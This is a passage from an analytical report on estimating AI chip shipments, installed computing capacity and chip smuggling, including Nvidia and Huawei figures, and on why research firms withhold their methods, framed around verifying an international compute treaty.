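| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 3% |
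| Other Chinese makers | about 341,000 | 9% |
| Total | about 4 million | |

The row for other Chinese makers is IDC's total of 1.65 million Chinese cards minus those of the four named companies. The Cambricon figure is the only one in the table that can be checked against an exact company disclosure, and it is within a few per cent of the disclosed number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* gives T-Head's total as 256,000, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

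Nvidia has the most chips in this table but may not have the most computing capacity. If all its cards were H20s, at 0.15 of an H100 each, they would equal 330,000 H100s. Huawei's 812,000 chips would equal about 540,000, assuming Epoch AI's mix of chip models. But 100,000 H200s would add as much capacity as 670,000 H20s, so a small number of the more powerful Nvidia chips could change the order.

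### Nvidia's 2.2 million cards

Nvidia's disclosed H20 sales account for only a fraction of IDC's figure. Epoch AI records $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter from late January to late April 2025 and estimates the average price at about $11,400:

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 = about 400,000 H20s

Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip gives between 350,000 and 460,000 chips. The quarter leaves out most of January, which would add roughly 90,000 more at the previous year's average rate, for a total of about 500,000 by the end of April.

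Sales then became much harder. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge. President Trump reversed the ban in July, but Chinese regulators privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Even if Nvidia had sold China all of the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that the ban had left unsold, the year's total would have been only about 1.2 million, a million fewer than IDC counted.

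IDC's later figures give some idea of when the gap arose. Baptista and Pan report that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and a million in the second. The figure for the first half of 2025 is more than double the number of H20s implied by Nvidia's revenue, so the later restrictions can't be the only cause of the gap.

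Cheaper cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 could account for much of the gap, if IDC counted them. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $19.7 billion across all products in the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026. Even if all of that revenue came from the 2.2 million cards, they would average about $8,900 each, less than an H20 costs. So if IDC's count is right, it must include many cheaper cards, or chips that reached China through customers based elsewhere.

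Some of those other customers are legitimate, such as Taiwanese server builders that sell to Chinese companies. Others smuggle chips that American law bars from China. Baptista and Pan note that IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included smuggled B200s and B300s. A count based on Nvidia's sales to China would be more likely to miss smuggled chips than one based on servers installed there, and the news reports don't explain which kind of evidence IDC used.

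Old stock could explain part of the difference, since a server maker may receive a card in one year and ship it inside a server in the next. But analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to Reuters figures that Epoch AI cites. Stock could explain the whole difference only if Chinese companies had kept nearly all of those H20s in storage into 2025 and then also bought Nvidia's unsold ones.

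IDC may also have assigned some cards to China because a Chinese company bought them for use abroad. That explanation would not cover rented chips. ByteDance, for example, uses Blackwell chips that belong to American cloud companies, as Patel and colleagues describe. IDC's estimate may also be too high.

The count for 2026 is even harder to explain with Nvidia's main AI chips. In February its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200s for Chinese customers, Lilly reports in *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*. The company's outlooks for February to April and for May to July both assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. According to Legis1, the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a hearing on 14 July. That was two weeks after the end of the period in which IDC counted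 678,000 cards.

Nvidia may have sold more than the outlook assumed, since an outlook is only a forecast. Cheaper cards could also explain the difference, though this is less likely if Nvidia books them as data-centre computing products. A list of the models in IDC's count would resolve much of the uncertainty. If a treaty body compared IDC's 2025 table with a truthful Chinese declaration of 500,000 H20s, it would find 1.7 million more cards in the table than in the declaration. Without the list, it could not tell whether the extra cards were smuggled chips, permitted cards outside the treaty's limits, or an error.

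### Estimates for 2026

Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 range from 250,000 chips to several million.

| Source | What it covers | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support | 250,000–300,000 |
| IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, from Bloomberg | Huawei's plan for the 910C | about 600,000 |
| IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, from Bloomberg | Huawei's plan for all Ascend dies | up to 1.6 million |
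| US officials, December 2025 | 910C production capacity | "a few million" |
| World Journal, from the Wall Street Journal | All Huawei AI chips | about 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | All Ascend chips | 1.5 million |
| Baptista and Pan, from IDC | Huawei shipments in China, January to June | 572,000 |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million is for dies, while the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million is for chips. The planned 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies. The other 400,000 dies would make at most 400,000 chips, for a total of at most one million. The Journal's later forecast was therefore at least 50% higher.

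If IDC's count is right, Huawei had passed the SemiAnalysis forecast by the middle of the year. Patel and colleagues had assumed that China would use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and that smugglers would bring in no more. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative but considered it unsuitable for leading language models. However, Epoch AI concludes that the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its estimate, probably has memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones. This gives the chip half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on bandwidth. A treaty body that had used HBM supply to calculate China's maximum output would also have left out these chips.

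Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total agrees with the Wall Street Journal's, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 from a press report of Huawei's plans. They also differ on the mix of chips. The Journal expected 750,000 from the Ascend 950 family, while Epoch AI's figures for the two versions of the 950 add up to 1.07 million.

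IDC's half-year count of 572,000 is consistent with a 2026 total of 1.5 million if Huawei's sales follow the same pattern as in 2025, when about 37% of its shipments came in the first half. At that share, the full-year total would be about 1.55 million. Computing capacity would grow more slowly than the number of chips because the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C. Epoch AI's estimates rise by 88% in chips, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but by 66% in H100-equivalents, from 530,000 to 880,000.

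### The numbers in the American export debate

Kessler gave his figure of 200,000 in response to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The low number supported the view that export controls were limiting Huawei's output, though he warned against "a false sense of security". Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei would ship four times as many chips, but they also concluded that the controls were working, because a shortage of memory would cut output in 2026. They wanted Washington to tighten restrictions on HBM and the equipment used to make it.

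A much higher forecast of Huawei's output then helped to justify relaxing the controls. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. He had concluded that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reported that officials had also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Earlier forecasts had put 2025 production at only a few hundred thousand, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*.

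If Huawei could soon supply China by itself, withholding the H200 would achieve little and leave Huawei without competition. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, supported the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. Within days he said that China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

The public reports don't explain how officials reached "a few million". The officials may have counted dies without considering memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that China's factories could produce, and about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese memory. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks, nearly twice the 13 million that Patel and colleagues estimated China had ever obtained from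 abroad.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), challenged the forecast in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December. He pointed out that TechInsights had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix inside the 910C, and he doubted that China could make the chip at scale without them. He also objected to the performance comparison. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 but uses more than five times as many chips. Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision. His letter refers to "nearly three million chips" that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

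Opponents of the sales also questioned how well each Huawei chip performs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI's conversion, which uses rated speed, gives about 77%. Using 60% instead of 77% lowers the total for SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

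These disagreements barely change Huawei's position relative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% at the extremes of its ranges. Even three million 910Cs, worth about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, would be a tenth of Nvidia's output. The choice of figure would matter far more under a treaty that limited China's new chips. If the limit were one million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei's output would be within the limit according to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000, but more than twice the limit according to the American officials' forecast.

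## From chips shipped to chips in service

Checking a yearly limit on a state's new chips requires a count of shipments, while checking a limit on its total computing capacity requires a figure for the installed base. To work out the installed base from shipments, an analyst has to estimate how many old chips still work and how many new ones have not yet been switched on, and decide which state's limit each chip counts towards.

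### Retirement and growth

An analyst can calculate the installed base year by year:

Installed base = sum over all years of (chips shipped that year × share of those chips still working)

Epoch AI estimates that a chip lasts three to six years. That range makes the share of chips still working very uncertain, but fast growth in shipments limits the effect because most chips are recent. Suppose shipments double every year and reach 100 chips this year. All shipments so far would add up to almost 200 chips, with 175 of them (100 + 50 + 25) shipped in the latest three years. The installed base would be 175 if every chip failed after three years and 197 if every chip failed after six.

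Old chips make up even less of the world's computing capacity because they are slower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips more than three years old would provide less than 4% of the total.

The assumed lifespan of chips affects estimates of the installed base much more when growth in shipments slows, because a larger share of all chips shipped are then old. If shipments grew by 20% a year, the installed base would be 42% of all past shipments with a three-year lifespan, or 67% with a six-year lifespan. Estimates of the installed base would therefore become less certain as a treaty slowed chip production.

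*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would normally approve chip sales between member states but would be stricter about chip-making equipment, partly because a chip typically lasts only a few years. If owners kept their chips running longer, each sale would add to a state's capacity for longer than the draft assumes.

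Evidence on chip retirement is scarce, even for companies that publish a lot. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022. Epoch AI had to assume that about half of them left service in 2023. It also assumes that CoreWeave will retire none in 2026, because customers still want older chips.

A retired chip may also still work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that inspectors verify the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, so that nobody can secretly resell them. Without this verification, a treaty body that subtracts retired chips from its count could be leaving out chips that had only been resold.

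### Chips waiting for servers or electricity

Currently, new chips that are not yet running create more uncertainty than old ones. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running then. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

Part of the delay arises because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. Once the finished server reaches a data centre, installation can take weeks or months. The delay also changes over time. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave took about three months to put chips into service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year.

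CoreWeave's stored chips are hard to count. Epoch AI states that the company had 79,000 GPUs waiting for electricity at the end of 2025. But it also estimates that CoreWeave owned 520,000 GPUs and had 497,000 in service, which leaves only 23,000 in storage, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Nvidia's own inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude it. A treaty would need a rule for chips that are not yet in service. If it limited only chips in service, a state could legally stockpile chips, then switch them on within weeks.

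### Owner, location and user

A chip can be in one country, its owner in a second and its user in a third. The American company Oracle rents chips to the Chinese company ByteDance. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* identifies an Oracle–ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, as the biggest variable in its estimate of the chips that China uses abroad. If Oracle owns those chips, they count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

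The choice can double China's total. This table adds up ChinaTalk's median estimates and compares them with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

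The estimate for rented chips is about one million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million. Although the two totals match, ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

A reader's comment under the article mentions a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly close to the estimate for chips inside China, or 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. A treaty declaration would have to specify the type of arithmetic to be useful.

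### Epoch AI's ownership figures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a public dataset that assigns chips to the companies that own them. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the computing capacity in the dataset, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. The dataset also omits Chinese chip makers other than Huawei, and ChinaTalk credits those makers with about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

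Epoch AI's dataset uses commercial estimates to divide the hyperscalers' part of Nvidia's sales among them. For the four largest, Epoch AI averages Bloomberg's estimates of each company's share with the proportions in Omdia's table of Hopper buyers. For 2024, this gives Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because 11% would have implied that a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia just as Meta was spending much more on AI.

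Omdia's estimates of each buyer's share may be wrong. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan. For AMD's chips, the split between buyers starts from Omdia's figures alone. Epoch AI warns that its dataset is no substitute for the proprietary research it relies on.

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers provide a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue but own around 60% of the computing capacity of its chips. This is because they pay lower prices than other buyers and don't buy the slower chips that Nvidia makes for China. Epoch AI's 71% figure is higher still because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

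Revisions are harder to follow. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its world total because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The announcement that gave the hyperscalers "over 70%" had appeared nine days earlier. If that share used the uncorrected total, the correction should have raised it to about 74%, not 71%. At the end of April, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the dataset. Counting its median estimate of these chips would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8%, but the announcement still gives the lower figure.

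### Who uses the chips

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of them used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
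| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 31% of all the capacity sold by then. If chips take six months to install, it is 51% of the capacity in service.

OpenAI's figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

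A chip's user can change without the chip moving. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A treaty body that set limits on developers would need to see rental contracts as well as shipment records.

### Chips smuggled to China

Nvidia's chips can reach their final owners through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that following every chip's paperwork along this chain would not be feasible. Estimates of smuggling therefore extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found.

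| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first estimate is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips and send some on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers this evidence unreliable.

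ChinaTalk started from the CNAS median for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. Its median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, to 312,000, after American prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of chip diversion to China. The first starts with 12 alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of which involve Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales up the result to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, and the final estimate is a weighted blend of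 the two.

The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose that known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China. The total would be 250,000 if those cases were 80% of all smuggling, and two million if they were 10%. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Its report gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

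The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result directly, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS assumptions about sellers in its second calculation. IDC counted about a million more Nvidia cards in China than Nvidia's known sales could explain, and the three estimates leave most of that gap unexplained. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, for example, is 280,000 smuggled chips.

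A company may import more chips than inspectors later find at its sites. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. We can't tell from this difference where the other roughly 50,000 chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

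Even a site visit can mislead inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Supermicro indictment, which alleges that smugglers filled a facility with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. They recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works.

New cases can also change the figures for earlier years. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest of a Californian server business's owner on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that the business sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

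### Checking with electricity and satellite images

Electricity provides a way to estimate the chips at a site without shipment records:

Chips at a site = power available for computing ÷ power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network

Epoch AI estimates the available power from permits, company statements and satellite images. Large data centres usually have cooling equipment outside, and the number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can remove. When Epoch AI compared this method with other evidence, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the method to fit the reference data.

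Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has no such cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits for backup generators and on images that show when each building was finished. It estimates that the first seven buildings had 398 megawatts for computing in October 2025 and held 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 450,000 Trainium2 chips. That month, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, so the estimate was about 10% too low.

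This worked because Amazon had confirmed the type of chip. An inspector who guessed the wrong type would get both the number of chips and their capacity badly wrong. The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reports that Amazon fits in twice as many chips for the same electricity as it could with Nvidia's more powerful ones. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 needs about 2,080 watts, including its share of other equipment. The same 398 megawatts would therefore run about 190,000 B200s, with roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents of capacity.

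Later figures for the site involve more guesswork. By October 2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. It describes the site as using Trainium2, but its figures give the two newest buildings almost 40% more computing capacity per megawatt than the first 16. That ratio matches its projection for future Trainium3 buildings, so it may have assumed the two buildings use the newer chip too. It also assumed they were running because enough time had passed since workers finished the roofs. Analysts can disagree about such judgements. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

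Satellite images cannot show whether a finished building is full of chips or empty, but they are better at testing claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations.

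Many sites are also missing from the count. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in service, with a range of 30% to 78%. Data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of capacity. Coverage of China has been much lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different database and found that it included only 10% to 20% of China's computing performance.

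Both coverage figures depend on estimates of the total. Epoch AI compared its sites with its own estimate of chip sales, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used IDC's total for China. If IDC's total was too high, the database missed less than it seemed to. Inspectors who relied on satellites would need a separate count of chips to know how many they had missed.

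## Why the methods are kept confidential

Research firms sell estimates of AI chip shipments and installed base, but their customers can't fully check them. A firm can withhold its figures, the model that produces them, the inputs to that model, and the identities of the people who supplied the inputs. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but most justify withholding only one or two of these items.

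### What each audience can see

| What a firm can withhold | The public | A subscriber | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures, such as chips by model and buyer | A few totals | Everything in the product it bought | The same as a subscriber, if it pays |
| Model, the calculation that turns inputs into figures | An outline | Varies, from finished reports to a workbook and calls with analysts | The same as a subscriber |
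| Inputs, such as wafer orders, yields and interview notes | Occasional examples | Some estimated inputs, but probably not interview notes | The same, unless it can compel disclosure |
| Identity of sources | Broad descriptions | Broad descriptions | The same, unless it can compel disclosure |

SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions* lists fourteen industry models, and buyers of several get an introductory call about the method. SemiAnalysis says its accelerator model includes wafer orders, packaging yields and memory prices, so subscribers can see many of the inputs. But these inputs are themselves estimates, and the public description does not indicate that subscribers learn the evidence behind each one. The firm describes its sources only as "analyst networks across the industry", more than 40 conferences a year and a laboratory that takes hardware apart.

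The datasheet and reports in TrendForce's AI server package contain finished results, so TrendForce's customers may learn less about the model than SemiAnalysis's do.

Firms disclose more when their evidence is already public. SemiAnalysis lists property records, permits, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests as sources for its model of the world's data centres. It also states what its model of Chinese data centres probably misses, including projects below 30 megawatts and sites that government bodies run for their own use. A treaty body would want a similar list of gaps for chip estimates, and a firm could publish one without revealing any source.

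Government agencies are among SemiAnalysis's customers, but that gives them no special right to see more than anyone else. An agency with investigative powers could demand further records. Lawsuits offer a possible model for limited access. IDC lets parties use its data in litigation if a court has issued a protective order restricting who may see the evidence, or if the parties can prove that a "Confidentiality Ring" does the same. The party using the data must also have paid for it and signed an agreement with IDC. These rules cover IDC's data and don't guarantee access to its calculations or contacts.

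### The figures are the product

Research firms recover the cost of collecting figures by selling them to many customers. One reseller lists TrendForce's package on high-bandwidth memory at $25,000 a year for five users. If a subscriber could post the contents online, few others would pay for them.

Licences therefore restrict what customers can pass on. TrendForce's *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Membership Services* (2021) let clients use reports internally but barred them from copying or distributing any part without written consent. TechInsights (2024) limits access to employees and contractors who have their own accounts and a duty of confidentiality.

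Omdia's owner, Informa TechTarget, has similar rules. For one group of Omdia services, its *Service Specific Terms and Conditions* (2025) prohibits advisory clients from "sharing, transferring, or distributing information" in the research to third parties. The company's *Content Use, Rights, and Attribution Policy*, in force since July 2026, requires written permission for public references and for uses related to securities. Clients who cite the company's data or market shares must add a warning that third parties rely on the results at their own risk. If a treaty body used Omdia's figures to accuse a state, that state would be one of those third parties.

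IDC's rules would be a particular problem for a treaty body. IDC warns clients in its *Eligible Research Details* that external use of calculations based on its data "will likely be refused". Inspectors would be making such calculations if they converted cards into H100-equivalents or subtracted a state's declaration from IDC's total. They could use the results internally but would need IDC's permission to publish them. They might also need permission to show member states the underlying report, because IDC prohibits clients from sharing research documents with third parties unless the client has bought that right.

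The same rules make it difficult for clients to publish a check of IDC's past accuracy. Data for external use should be less than 18 months old, and forecasts and market shares must come from the latest edition, so printing a three-year-old forecast beside the actual result would break the rules. IDC may want to stop people quoting figures it has replaced, which is a problem in press reports of chip estimates. Protecting sales is a weak reason for the restriction, since few customers would pay much for an old forecast alone.

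Commercial interest is a good reason to withhold current figures. It can also justify withholding the model and inputs if a competitor could use them to reproduce the figures, and the names of sources if a competitor could approach them. But a firm can publish a method and still claim it as intellectual property. SemiAnalysis' *Legal Notice* makes that claim for the methodology of ClusterMAX, its ratings of companies that rent out GPUs, yet the firm has published an explanation of how the ratings work. It also publishes the code and data for InferenceX, a test of how fast different chips run language models, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the test. Chip counts are harder to reproduce because they depend partly on information from private contacts, so publishing the inputs would give competitors something they could not easily collect themselves.

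### Sources with confidentiality agreements

Chip makers and server assemblers usually require their employees and suppliers to sign confidentiality agreements. An employee who tells an analyst how many racks a factory built last month may be breaking that agreement, and could lose their job or face a lawsuit. If the analyst exposed that employee, other contacts would probably stop talking.

This is a strong reason to hide the identity of sources. It can also justify hiding an input that would reveal who supplied it. For example, few people at each of the three main memory makers would know how many stacks one customer received in a given month. An analyst can reduce the risk by combining several months or rounding the number, but this makes the number less useful to an inspector.

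A firm can honor its confidentiality agreements and still publish its model, because the formula that multiplies packaging wafers by chips per wafer and yield contains nothing that could identify a source. Epoch AI, for example, relies heavily on conversations with unnamed experts to estimate how Google's chip production divides among TPU generations. It publishes the resulting shares as ranges, along with the code that uses them. Readers can change the shares and see how much the chip count moves, but they can't tell how well informed the experts were.

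Some inputs do not require a confidential source. Analysts can measure die size by opening a finished chip and take revenue from company accounts. A firm could disclose these inputs without putting anyone at risk, although it might still want to keep them from competitors.

### Inside information

Analysts and their contacts also risk breaking securities law. American law generally prohibits trading on material non-public information that someone disclosed in breach of a duty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The person who disclosed the information can also be guilty, even if someone else made the trade.

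*United States v. Jiau* involved Nvidia. Winifred Jiau was a consultant for Primary Global Research, an "expert network" that connected investors with paid specialists from the industries they followed. She gave hedge-fund managers the financial results of Nvidia and another chip company, Marvell, before the companies announced them. A New York jury convicted her in 2011, and the judge sentenced her to four years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013.

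Shipment figures can raise the same insider-trading problem as leaked accounts. Someone who knew how many chips Nvidia had sold in a quarter could multiply by the average price to estimate its revenue before the announcement. Analysts try to stay within the law by assembling many small facts, none of which would be material alone. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* describes how staff are trained on inside information, must get approval before every trade, and face restrictions on trading hundreds of securities. Research for institutional investors must be reviewed by a qualified supervisor before publication, but the newsletter is exempt from this requirement.

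Securities law gives analysts a reason to reject some inputs, but it is a poor reason to hide the model, and it doesn't require them to restrict finished figures to paying customers. If a firm published a lawfully obtained figure to everyone at once, no group of investors would have an advantage. Sources may want anonymity because they fear prosecution, but an analyst's promise of anonymity doesn't necessarily protect them from a securities regulator's investigation.

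A treaty body that can't see the inputs can't tell whether the analyst obtained them lawfully. If an estimate depended on one illegal leak, a prosecution could cut off the information, and inspectors might know that the estimate had suddenly become less accurate but not why.

### Data from rival companies

Competition law restricts exchanges of recent, company-level data between rivals because such data can help them coordinate prices or output without an explicit agreement. In a leading European case, eight companies with almost 90% of the British tractor market shared registration data through a trade association, which let each company follow its rivals' sales by model and area. The European Commission ruled against the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 1998.

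American authorities once gave more precise guidance. Their guidelines for surveys of health-care prices and wages, which companies in other industries also followed, generally treated an exchange as safe if it met these conditions:

- a third party managed the survey
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic
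- recipients could not identify any provider's data

The authorities withdrew the guidelines in 2023. The guidelines had required at least five contributors, so an exchange among the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory could not have met that condition.

These laws can justify withholding inputs that rival companies supplied, and any figures detailed enough to reveal them. They don't justify withholding the model or the identity of every source. They also don't generally prevent an analyst from estimating a company's chips from outside evidence and selling the result. For example, SemiAnalysis advertises its accelerator model to hyperscalers as a way to learn which accelerators each rival will deploy through 2030, and how many.

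A company could give a treaty body exact sales figures without giving them to rivals, because the body is not a competitor. The main legal concern would be how the body used the data afterwards. If it published recent figures for each company, rivals could see each other's sales in the way competition law is meant to prevent.

### Epoch AI's open alternative

Epoch AI publishes its code for Nvidia, AMD and Google chips, its price assumptions, and 90% ranges for many of its results. Anyone who doubts a price can replace it and rerun the calculation. Readers can also see where Epoch AI relied on judgement. For example, it thought the available evidence supported a price of $35,000 to $40,000 for a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems but used $33,000 to $42,000, which it called "a somewhat unprincipled widening". Commercial models probably contain similar judgements, but outsiders cannot see them.

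But Epoch AI has fewer private sources than the commercial firms, so it takes some of its inputs from research it can't inspect. It based that GB200 price partly on a SemiAnalysis estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million per rack and an HSBC estimate of $2.6 million. It also relied on SemiAnalysis for the timing of Amazon's Trainium2 production and for much of its Huawei count. Readers can use the published code to check Epoch AI's arithmetic, but they have to trust the prices and volumes it took from SemiAnalysis.

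If all analysts published as much as Epoch AI does, some of their contacts might stop talking to them, and the estimates could become less accurate. But the commercial firms could publish error ranges and a record of past forecasts without identifying anyone.

### Two estimates that agree

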